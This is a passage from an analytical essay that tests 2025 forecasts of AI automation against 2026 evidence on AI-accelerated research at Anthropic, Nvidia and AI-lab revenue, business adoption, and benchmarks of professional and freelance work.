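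Greenblatt had tried it himself on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result came close to a sizeable commercial program in some respects and beat it in others, but it had bugs and lacked features. The code was low quality. Greenblatt also cited a C compiler that Claude had written almost entirely on its own. He found AI especially good at making replacements for existing software, where the original shows how the program should behave.

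A project of this kind may be long without being hard. Greenblatt remarked that a lot of software is just many different things that somebody needs to do. An AI that can finish and check each piece in a day can eventually finish a year's worth of them. Some of Greenblatt's person-years may therefore be closer to a series of short tasks, which METR would not count as one long task. He thinks a core question is how often an engineer must understand the whole system to build a part well. Programs that run across many computers at once, or that depend on difficult algorithms, are much harder to build in small steps.

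His estimates of reliability support the same conclusion. He expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% chance of completing checkable projects that take a person years or decades, but a 90% chance only on those that take roughly hours or days. The Game Boy test suggests one reason for such a gap. An agent that relies on its own tests can fix only the failures those tests reveal, and complicated software has many failures that appear only in rare situations.

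Greenblatt also thought that little AI research was checkable. Experiments on large models are expensive, and someone has to choose which are worth running and interpret the results. AI could build some internal tools, run some small experiments and turn precise designs into fast code. He expected this to speed up the work moderately, until some other part of it held the companies back.

When he gave his system an AI research problem that people had already worked on heavily, it made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. It was poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments. He thought that, at the current pace, AI was at least several years from using expensive experiments better than the best human experts. Scarce computing power makes this skill more important, because a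 laboratory with unlimited chips could try all the bad ideas as well as the good ones.

### How much instant coding could add

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and 40 of them go on coding. If AI makes the coding instant and changes nothing else, the project still takes 60 hours, so research goes 100/60 = 1.67 times as fast. In general, if coding takes a share *s* of the time and becomes *k* times as fast, the whole speeds up by

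1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

This is known as Amdahl's law. With *s* at 40%, it gives:

| Speed-up in coding | Speed-up in research |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 times |
| 4 times | 1.43 times |
| 8 times | 1.54 times |
| Instant | 1.67 times |

Most of the possible gain comes from the first increases in speed. Greenblatt's estimate that engineers who work ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by about 70% matches this formula if engineering takes about 46% of the time. Erdil's definition of a software-only singularity requires a tenfold speed-up, which automating coding alone could not produce because AI would have to make at least 90% of the work instant.

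Anthropic has already run into some of these limits. Its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and its staff have more ideas and new projects than the company can pursue.

The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work, but Anthropic's figures suggest otherwise. If the mix were fixed, the amount of code could grow no faster than the research it served, and an eightfold rise would mean that non-coding work had previously taken at most an eighth of the time. Kwa, who works at METR, applied this kind of reasoning to Anthropic's figure, and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. More likely, people write more code when it takes less effort, including code they would not have bothered with before, such as the exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs that Anthropic mentions.

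If extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, the limit is higher. Economists often model output as one input raised to a power, multiplied by another input raised to a different power. With powers of 0.4 for code and 0.6 for everything else, eight times as much code gives 2.3 times as much research, with everything else unchanged. Erdil and Patel had a similar disagreement about chips. The overall speedup from automating one part of research depends on how easily more of that part can replace the rest, and nobody has measured this well.

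### AI on the rest of the research

The limit also rises if AI speeds up the other 60 hours. Anthropic has tested several parts of that work. In one test, it gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The test is a good measure of AI's progress on a fixed task, but it doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast, because the starting code had a lot of room for improvement.

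In a harder test, the AI chose the experiments. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

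Anthropic also tested whether Claude could steer research. It picked 129 moments from real coding sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' choice only about 20% of the time.

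Mythos Preview could therefore often suggest something better when a researcher had made a mistake, but seldom when the researcher had decided well. Its advice could still save researchers a lot of time if they follow it only when they are stuck. An AI would need to do much better than this to run a research programme.

### Whether AI research has sped up

Until the autumn of 2026, the public evidence gave some support to long timelines, because these gains had no equally clear effect on the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible.

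METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company. About two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment, held some 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

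METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident the company had not achieved the speedup by increasing its computing power faster than before.

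METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to speed up at least 44% of the work to do this, even if it cut the time for that part to zero. The people METR interviewed said AI contributed mainly by assisting researchers, not by doing work entirely alone.

Forecasters with short timelines took this very seriously. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought it put progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He calculated that a naive extrapolation would give recursive self-improvement, where AI designs and builds its own successor, in less than a year. He also noted that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A twofold speed-up would therefore have surprised even Greenblatt, whose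 timelines are much shorter than Erdil's.

The size of the speedup METR estimated for Anthropic is uncertain. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

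Epoch AI's own index has risen steadily since September 2024, without such an acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of the recent rise in Epoch AI's. If he is right, AI may be improving faster at AI research than it is overall. That would be good evidence for an early Automated Coder, and weaker evidence for full automation of remote work.

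Much of the timing also depends on models that the public cannot use. Three unreleased models contribute to the steeper trend, and Zvi accepted that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from the report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

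Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual workers do. If the estimate were accurate, a twelvefold rise in personal output had produced less than a twofold rise in progress, which is the kind of result Erdil's argument about bottlenecks predicts.

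Anthropic's position changed within days of the report. Its safety policy contains a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a 10 November filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The document accompanying its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated a day earlier and concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold with its July models.

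One company's acceleration over one year is not much data. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that the existing evidence is too thin to forecast how automated AI research will progress, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. Companies also choose what to publish, and the public version of this year's best investigation omits its most informative part.

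### Erdil's two premises

Erdil thought a software-only singularity was unlikely, mainly because AI research would be about as hard to automate as remote work in general and would run short of computing power. The laboratories have tested the first reason reasonably well, at least for parts of the job. AI quickly took over coding and running well-defined experiments, but lagged at choosing problems, designing good software and judging results. This is close to what the Mechanize founders described in 2025. People are still involved in every part of Anthropic's research that has been measured.

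The founders do not seem to have allowed for how much an AI assistant could do. If METR's central estimate is right, AI nearly doubled the pace of progress at a leading company without fully automating any part of its research. The argument for short timelines requires only that faster research soon produces better assistants, which speed up research again. So Erdil's first premise still describes the work accurately, but it supports his date less than it did in April 2025.

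Nobody has tested the premise about computing power directly, because every leading laboratory has kept adding chips. If the supply of chips had strictly set the pace of progress, extra research effort could not have doubled that pace while computing grew on trend, so METR's finding is evidence against the strictest version of the premise. The finding is compatible with a milder version, in which each increase in research effort adds less than the one before until more chips arrive.

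OpenAI calls computing power a limiting factor that may matter more as other obstacles disappear. Its experience in August fits this. New security rules cut the computing that its researchers could give to experiments on GPT-6 Astra by 59% in a week. The researchers put more computing into other models and made up about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had other experiments waiting for chips. METR saw no significant shortage of computing, data or ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted much of the analysis.

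A twofold acceleration at a company whose hardware was growing is still far from what Erdil would count as a software-only singularity. Data on how much similar teams achieve with different amounts of hardware would better test his second premise. Besiroglu asked laboratories for this data in 2025, but none has published it yet.

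## Weigh revenue and business adoption

Erdil considered revenue the most reliable trend to extrapolate and Nvidia's revenue the best series to use. Nvidia has since published seven more quarters of results, enough to check his method by its own standard.

### Nvidia's revenue since the forecast

Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter to 26 January 2025, the last with results available to Erdil, or $157 billion annualised (four times the quarter's revenue) (Nvidia, 2025). The projections below are new calculations from his two extreme cases, not figures he published. The straight-line case adds $20 billion every quarter, and the case without a slowdown reaches $20 trillion in seven and a half years, the middle of his range.

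| Annualised revenue | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $277 billion | $297 billion |
| No slowdown | $414 billion | $487 billion |
| Actual | $385 billion | $463 billion |

Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to 26 July and $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, or about $385 billion and $463 billion annualised. The July figure was about four fifths of the way from the straight line to the no-slowdown trend, and the October figure was nearly nine tenths of the way. In the latest quarter Nvidia added $78 billion of annualised revenue, almost four times the pace Erdil had observed.

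Erdil's preferred path has growth slowing by about 30% at each doubling, but he did not specify the initial growth rate. If the first doubling after January 2025 took a year, the path gives $466 billion for October 2026, within 1% of the actual figure.

The match is less impressive than it looks because Nvidia first fell behind the path and then caught up by growing faster, when Erdil's assumption required its growth to slow. Its revenue grew by 78% in the year to January 2025 and by 103% in the year to October 2026, compared with 73% on the path for the later year.

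October's revenue level is 5.4 doublings short of $20 trillion, compared with seven in January 2025. The next table gives the year in which revenue would reach $20 trillion if the first doubling from each starting point takes a year.

| Fall in the growth rate at each doubling | Counting from January 2025 | Counting from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2032 | 2032 |
| 10% | 2035 | 2034 |
| 20% | 2040 | 2036 |
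| 30% | 2051 | 2041 |

Without a slowdown, the date is about 2032 from either starting point. With a 30% slowdown, it moves from 2051 to 2041, only because growth had not slowed yet and the same assumption now starts from a higher level. With the same slowdown, July's results gave 2041 to 2044, depending on whether the current pace means the past year's growth or the average since January 2025. October's results give 2040 to 2042.

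Whether the forecast date falls in the early 2030s or the 2040s therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed slowdown. Growth has held up so far, so someone using Erdil's method should now put the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years above his 30%, but only somewhat, because 21 months is a small part of the forecast period.

Chip-making capacity is also a reason to expect the slowdown later. In the interview, Patel estimated that AI used about 5% of the most advanced capacity. Using all of it would allow a 20-fold increase, or 4.3 doublings, which is fewer than the seven that Nvidia's revenue needed from January 2025. After that, growth would have to come from more factories, better chips or higher prices. According to Wiblin, the number of working machines that print such chips grows by only 20% a year, so it takes almost four years to double.

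### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Besiroglu's revenue test for OpenAI was $500 billion a year, and he had said that $100 billion would not change his view much.

OpenAI told investors that its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which relied on a person familiar with the matter. That was nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reported that OpenAI declined to comment.

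OpenAI's run rate, one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, is less certain. Press reports in late September put it near $70 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reported that it had since come down to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gave about the same figure for the end of November, without naming a source. It added that the quarter was running nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal projections. The run rate is therefore about half the level that would not have impressed Besiroglu and a tenth of the level that would.

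Anthropic's figures are firmer because the company published them in its filing for a stock market listing. Its revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $68 billion annualised, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

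Some of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from a difference in how they count revenue. Anthropic includes everything that cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

Besiroglu was presumably interested in whichever AI company was leading. If Anthropic kept growing 47% a quarter, as it did in the third, it would reach $500 billion in annualised revenue around the end of 2027. If its growth slowed by 30% at each doubling, as Erdil assumed for the whole industry, it would get there in mid-2028. But its growth had fallen from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, a much sharper slowdown than Erdil assumed. If growth kept shrinking by the same proportion every quarter, annualised revenue would level off below $100 billion.

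Forecasts based on a few months of revenue now look too high. In July Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue had grown over the previous five and a half months at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. He noted that a naive extrapolation reached the size of the world economy in early 2028. Growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue by less than five in a year. He also thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined run rate above $200 billion by the end of 2026. With OpenAI at $50 billion, Anthropic would need to reach more than $150 billion, over twice its third-quarter pace, so that forecast was probably too high as well.

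Wiblin had warned that averages over such short periods were unreliable. His more modest conclusion, that customers who pay tens of billions of dollars for AI must be getting something useful from it, has held up better. But Erdil and Besiroglu never denied that AI was useful.

### Spending ahead of revenue, and the dotcom precedent

Nvidia's customers buy chips to meet the demand they expect, so its revenue can far exceed current revenue from AI services. Wiblin put the industry's investment in data centres at perhaps $600 billion in 2026 and estimated that the industry would need about $600 billion a year in revenue to earn a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion annualised. Other companies also sell AI services, but the gap is large.

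The commitments for future years are larger still. Anthropic has agreed to purchases and leases worth about $895 billion, 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, and nearly all of that is for computing. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia plainly expects growth to continue, and it has better information about orders than any outside forecaster. It would also lose a great deal if the orders stopped.

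By the autumn, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), AI and technology shares were selling off globally as investors began to doubt that spending on data centres would pay off quickly.

Erdil's main precedent for a sudden slowdown is the revenue of internet companies. If Nvidia's revenue followed the same pattern from October 2026, it would double only twice more in about 25 years and reach about $1.9 trillion around 2050, less than a tenth of Erdil's threshold. But one industry is weak evidence for a general rule, and Erdil picked this one because it slowed.

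A bust would also make revenue a worse guide to what AI can do. The internet kept improving after 2000 while many of its investors lost their money. AI companies might likewise keep making their models more capable on the chips they already own, even if sales of new chips stalled. Forecasts based on revenue trends would then put full automation of remote work too late.

### A short-timeline forecast from revenue

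Forecasters with short timelines have begun to use revenue too. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, which was using METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, added two more methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up engineers.

The group fits a curve relating the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. So far revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The group then extends the curve and guesses how much revenue the leading developer would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Because the curve depends on capability rather than the date, the forecast can allow for a slowdown in data-centre construction or for AI speeding up its own research.

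At Epoch AI's recent rate of 14 points a year, the curve implies that the leading developer's revenue grows almost ninefold every year. The group's forecasters expected a slowdown and estimated current growth at five to seven times a year. Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter, at 4.7 times a year, was already slightly below that range.

Kokotajlo's group trusts the speed-up method more, mainly because nobody knows what revenue an Automated Coder would correspond to. The group also notes that revenue depends on how much computing a company uses to serve customers and on its profit per sale. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is less convincing because he guessed the inputs himself, and the group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing beliefs.

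Erdil and the AI Futures Project get very different dates from revenue partly because they are forecasting different milestones. Erdil's milestone requires enough revenue to cover the wages of all remote workers, while the AI Futures Project's requires only what one company would earn when AI could replace its programmers. They also disagree about when revenue growth will slow and how sharply. If revenue grew fivefold every year, Anthropic alone would go from $68 billion to $20 trillion in about three and a half years. Neither side has forecast that, so both assume some slowdown.

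### Revenue per unit of compute

Erdil's second revenue argument did not depend on growth rates. He saw no reason for the industry's annual revenue per H100 chip, roughly $10,000, to rise dramatically before AI automated the economy.

By a crude estimate, AI revenue per unit of compute rose roughly 70% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew five- to sixfold over that year, judging from the growth rates reported for each, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. The estimate leaves out other AI companies, and the two may now be using a larger share of the world's chips than they did in 2025.

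Anthropic's accounts give a cleaner comparison. Between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, its spending on computing and infrastructure rose 329%, from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion, while its revenue rose about 13-fold, from roughly $2.6 billion to $33.2 billion. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing, including computing for research and training, therefore rose from about 58 cents to $1.77.

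Erdil measured revenue per chip rather than per dollar, so a change in chip prices could undermine this comparison, but recent price changes strengthen it. According to Wiblin, the cost of a given amount of computing had fallen by about 30% a year for a decade. The rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, then rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, although newer and better chips had become available. At market rents, a dollar bought less computing in mid-2026 than half a year earlier, so Anthropic's revenue per chip probably rose by at least as much as its revenue per dollar.

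The rise in rents is some evidence that chips have become more valuable to the companies that use them, but those companies can pay rent with investors' money, which weakens the evidence. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reported that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in a quarter when its revenue was $10 billion. Its adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%, which means its revenue rose from 40 cents to about 48 cents per dollar of costs.

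Erdil's expectation has therefore failed so far, clearly at Anthropic and probably across the industry. He had cited flat revenue per chip to answer the objection that companies would put AI on the best-paid work first, and Anthropic seems to have done something close to that with programming. This advantage is limited because the market for programming is finite and competitors can cut prices. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing fell from $1.82 in the first half of the year to about $1.72 in the third quarter, which could be the start of the decline Erdil expected or ordinary variation between quarters.

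### How far businesses have adopted AI

AI use has spread much more slowly than AI revenue has grown. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026). If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, every firm would use AI in about 13 years.

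Revenue grew faster because existing customers spent more. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year before, by the company's measure. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900, and more than half of the Fortune 500 were among them. Large companies have clearly adopted AI, but most firms are small, and the Census figure counts every firm equally.

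Most individual users still don't pay for AI either. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users.

Even large firms often cannot see the benefit of AI in their accounts. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%, which suggests that wider use has not yet led many more companies to see an effect on profits. That share does not measure whether gains grew at companies already reporting an effect.

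AI's effect should be easiest to see in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If both figures describe the same developers, 2.8 times as much coding produced 1.3 times as many releases. If releases are proportional to coding activity raised to a fixed power, that power is about a quarter, and ten times as much coding would produce only about 1.8 times as many releases. Released software must also find users, and AI-written code does little to help with that.

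### Slow diffusion or missing abilities

One of the two main explanations for the gap between AI's revenue and its effect on businesses is that capable technology takes a long time to spread. Patel presented Besiroglu with a version of this argument that he attributed to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In this version, the models are already close to general intelligence, but they lack training on workplace tools such as Slack and email, and users give them only a few minutes' worth of context about the job. Once companies fixed these problems, AI could take on far more of the work.

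Erdil thinks the missing abilities are larger than that, because people describe jobs too simply. A travel agent books flights and hotels, but booking takes a small fraction of the working day, so an AI that booked them perfectly would not replace the agent. A company can buy AI for the tasks it does well and still need nearly all its staff. If this explanation is right, AI revenue can rise quickly while few jobs disappear, until AI gains the missing abilities.

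Besiroglu also expects diffusion to be slow, so the two sides do not split neatly between the two explanations. He compares calling AI progress an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. He thinks AI will similarly need new supply chains, complementary inventions and customers for what it produces.

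If missing abilities explain the gap, low adoption directly supports Erdil. But if slow diffusion explains it, low adoption is no evidence against an early date, because the milestone concerns only what AI can do.

Companies that face almost no barriers to adopting AI can help separate the explanations. Anthropic has the best access to its own models, staff who know how to use them, and a strong incentive to save on salaries. It reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, a year after Amodei had expected AI to reach that share. Over the same year, Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170%, to 5,300. Slow diffusion cannot easily explain that growth, so the hiring is some evidence that AI still lacks abilities the company needs. But a company whose revenue had grown 13-fold would also be expected to hire. Annual revenue per employee rose from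 $1.4 million to $6.6 million, so AI may be letting Anthropic hire far fewer people than it otherwise would have.

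## Weigh performance on open-ended work

Erdil and Besiroglu expect full automation to take a long time, largely because they think a job is more than a set of well-defined tasks. A worker has to find out what a customer wants, combine information from many sources, and sometimes wait months to learn whether a decision was right. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would need only three to 18 months to learn to work from vague instructions.

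Several groups have since tested AI on work that looks more like a real job. Some gave it office assignments with full instructions, and one let it run a shop and a café. AI now does very well on the assignments but was losing money in both businesses by mid-2026.

### Office assignments with full instructions

OpenAI built GDPval to compare AI with professionals on the files they produce at work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations whose members together earn $3 trillion a year. The team chose occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital, and hired people with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own jobs. A task takes an expert about seven hours. One asks for a price quote for a hospital supplier's client, and another for a report on an insurance claim.

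Experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's file with a human expert's, with both files unlabeled. On a sample of 220 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

Each expert comparison takes more than an hour, so testers have turned to AI graders. In July Wiblin reported that AI graders preferred a human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, close to the 71% on which experts agreed with each other.

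However, a grader that works on older models can fail on newer ones. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, researchers tuned an AI judge until it accepted roughly 3% of older models' freelance projects, about the same share as human judges did. On two newer models, the AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

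The error on GDPval is probably smaller, because an AI can inspect a spreadsheet more easily than the 3D models and videos in those projects. Wiblin also pointed out that less than a year earlier, AI graders still preferred the human work, so the improvement is real. But the exact figure of under 5% is much less reliable than the 74% from human graders.

The most recent results no longer include people. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has a panel of AI judges compare the models' files with one another. In June its scale still put the human experts' work at about 1,000 points, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, an unsigned wiki article on systems-analysis.ru. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now fixes the scale by setting one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. In late November Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, with models from Meta and Moonshot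 AI within the margin of error, according to the company's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. These scores rank AI models well but don't allow a direct comparison with a professional.

GDPval's main weakness is that each task comes with everything the worker needs. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that people often have to work out what the task is, and they found that the models did worse with less context. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks ask for a forecast of a period that has since passed, so a model with web access can now look up the answer. They think a near-perfect score would mean that professionals delegate more and spend more of their time planning and checking, as programmers already do. All of this is compatible with Erdil's forecast date.

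### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that clients paid for, most of them from experienced workers on the freelance site Upwork. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings, music arrangements and data analysis. They took the freelancers 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and the average price was $633.

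Three people judge each AI submission, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's work. The judges agreed 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Failed submissions included corrupt files, drawings made of simple shapes and an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes.

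The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| AI agent or model | Automation rate | Projects accepted, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

Claims that AI fails on about 95% of freelance projects best match the early 2026 row and are now out of date. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, but the two organisations that run the index now list 15.8%. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, so the best models available in late 2026 may well do better.

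Part of the rise came from better working conditions. At launch the agents had one hour and little of the right software, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a spending limit of $30 per project. By July they had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI agent criticised each draft until it approved one or the money ran out. Better conditions can't explain the whole rise, because Opus 4.5 already had more time and software and scored only 3.75%. Fable 5 also scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 under the same arrangements, though with three times the budget.

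The cost also looks much less favourable than on METR's software tasks, where AI costs about 3% of what a person would charge. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each accepted project would cost about $950, or 1.5 times the average freelancer's price. That is an upper limit, because many attempts cost less than the cap. The client would also need someone to pick out the good submissions.

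How the work failed matters too. When a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone, Fable 5 produced a far better-looking ring than earlier models had, but its prongs were crude when viewed closely. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice these flaws.

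Still, the automation rate rose more than sixfold in nine months. Because the rate can't exceed 100%, it makes more sense to extend the odds of success, which rose from 1 to 39 to about 1 to 5. If the odds kept growing at that pace, the rate would pass 90% around the end of 2027 and 99% in late 2028. This projection is fragile because it uses only two points, the first based on six projects, and conditions improved between them.

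Even a score of 100% would fall short of full automation of remote work. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. It also leaves out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's position in search results. Freelance work also suits AI better than most jobs do, because the client writes down what they want and the freelancer needs to know little about the rest of the business.

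The researchers found that AI's success rate on the freelance projects was flat or even rose slightly with the hours a person had needed. Forecasts from METR's trend assume instead that AI succeeds less often as tasks get longer for people. AI still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but it finishes some digital art in minutes that takes people hours. Counting the doublings until AI can do month-long tasks is therefore a poor way to forecast when AI will be able to do this kind of work.

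### Messy files and a simulated business

AA-Briefcase, also from Artificial Analysis, includes some of the mess that the other tests remove. AI has to do a month's work in fields such as product management and industry strategy, sorting through thousands of disorganised files and balancing the demands of people who want different things. In July Wiblin reported that even the leader, Fable 5, met all of a task's requirements only about 3% of the time. Artificial Analysis has since released version 1.1 of the test.

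A 3% score counts only complete successes and leaves out many partial ones. Suppose a task had 20 requirements and the AI met each of them 84% of the time. If its failures were independent, it would meet all 20 in about 3% of tasks. An employer might find that AI very useful but would still need someone to find and fix about three mistakes per assignment.

Scores are much higher on long professional tasks with outcomes that graders can verify. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists 122 such tasks from 55 sub-industries, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model from October 2026, passed 45.9% of them. Its average score was higher, at 77.4%, presumably because that measure gives credit for partly finished work. The tasks and dates differ from those of AA-Briefcase, so the gap between 45.9% and 3% does not measure how much harder messy work is.

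Vending-Bench 2 tests whether AI can run a business over time. The AI starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and tries to make as much money as it can. According to Wiblin, the best models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The designers estimate that a good human player would make more than $60,000. Another year of tenfold growth would put the best models above that estimate.

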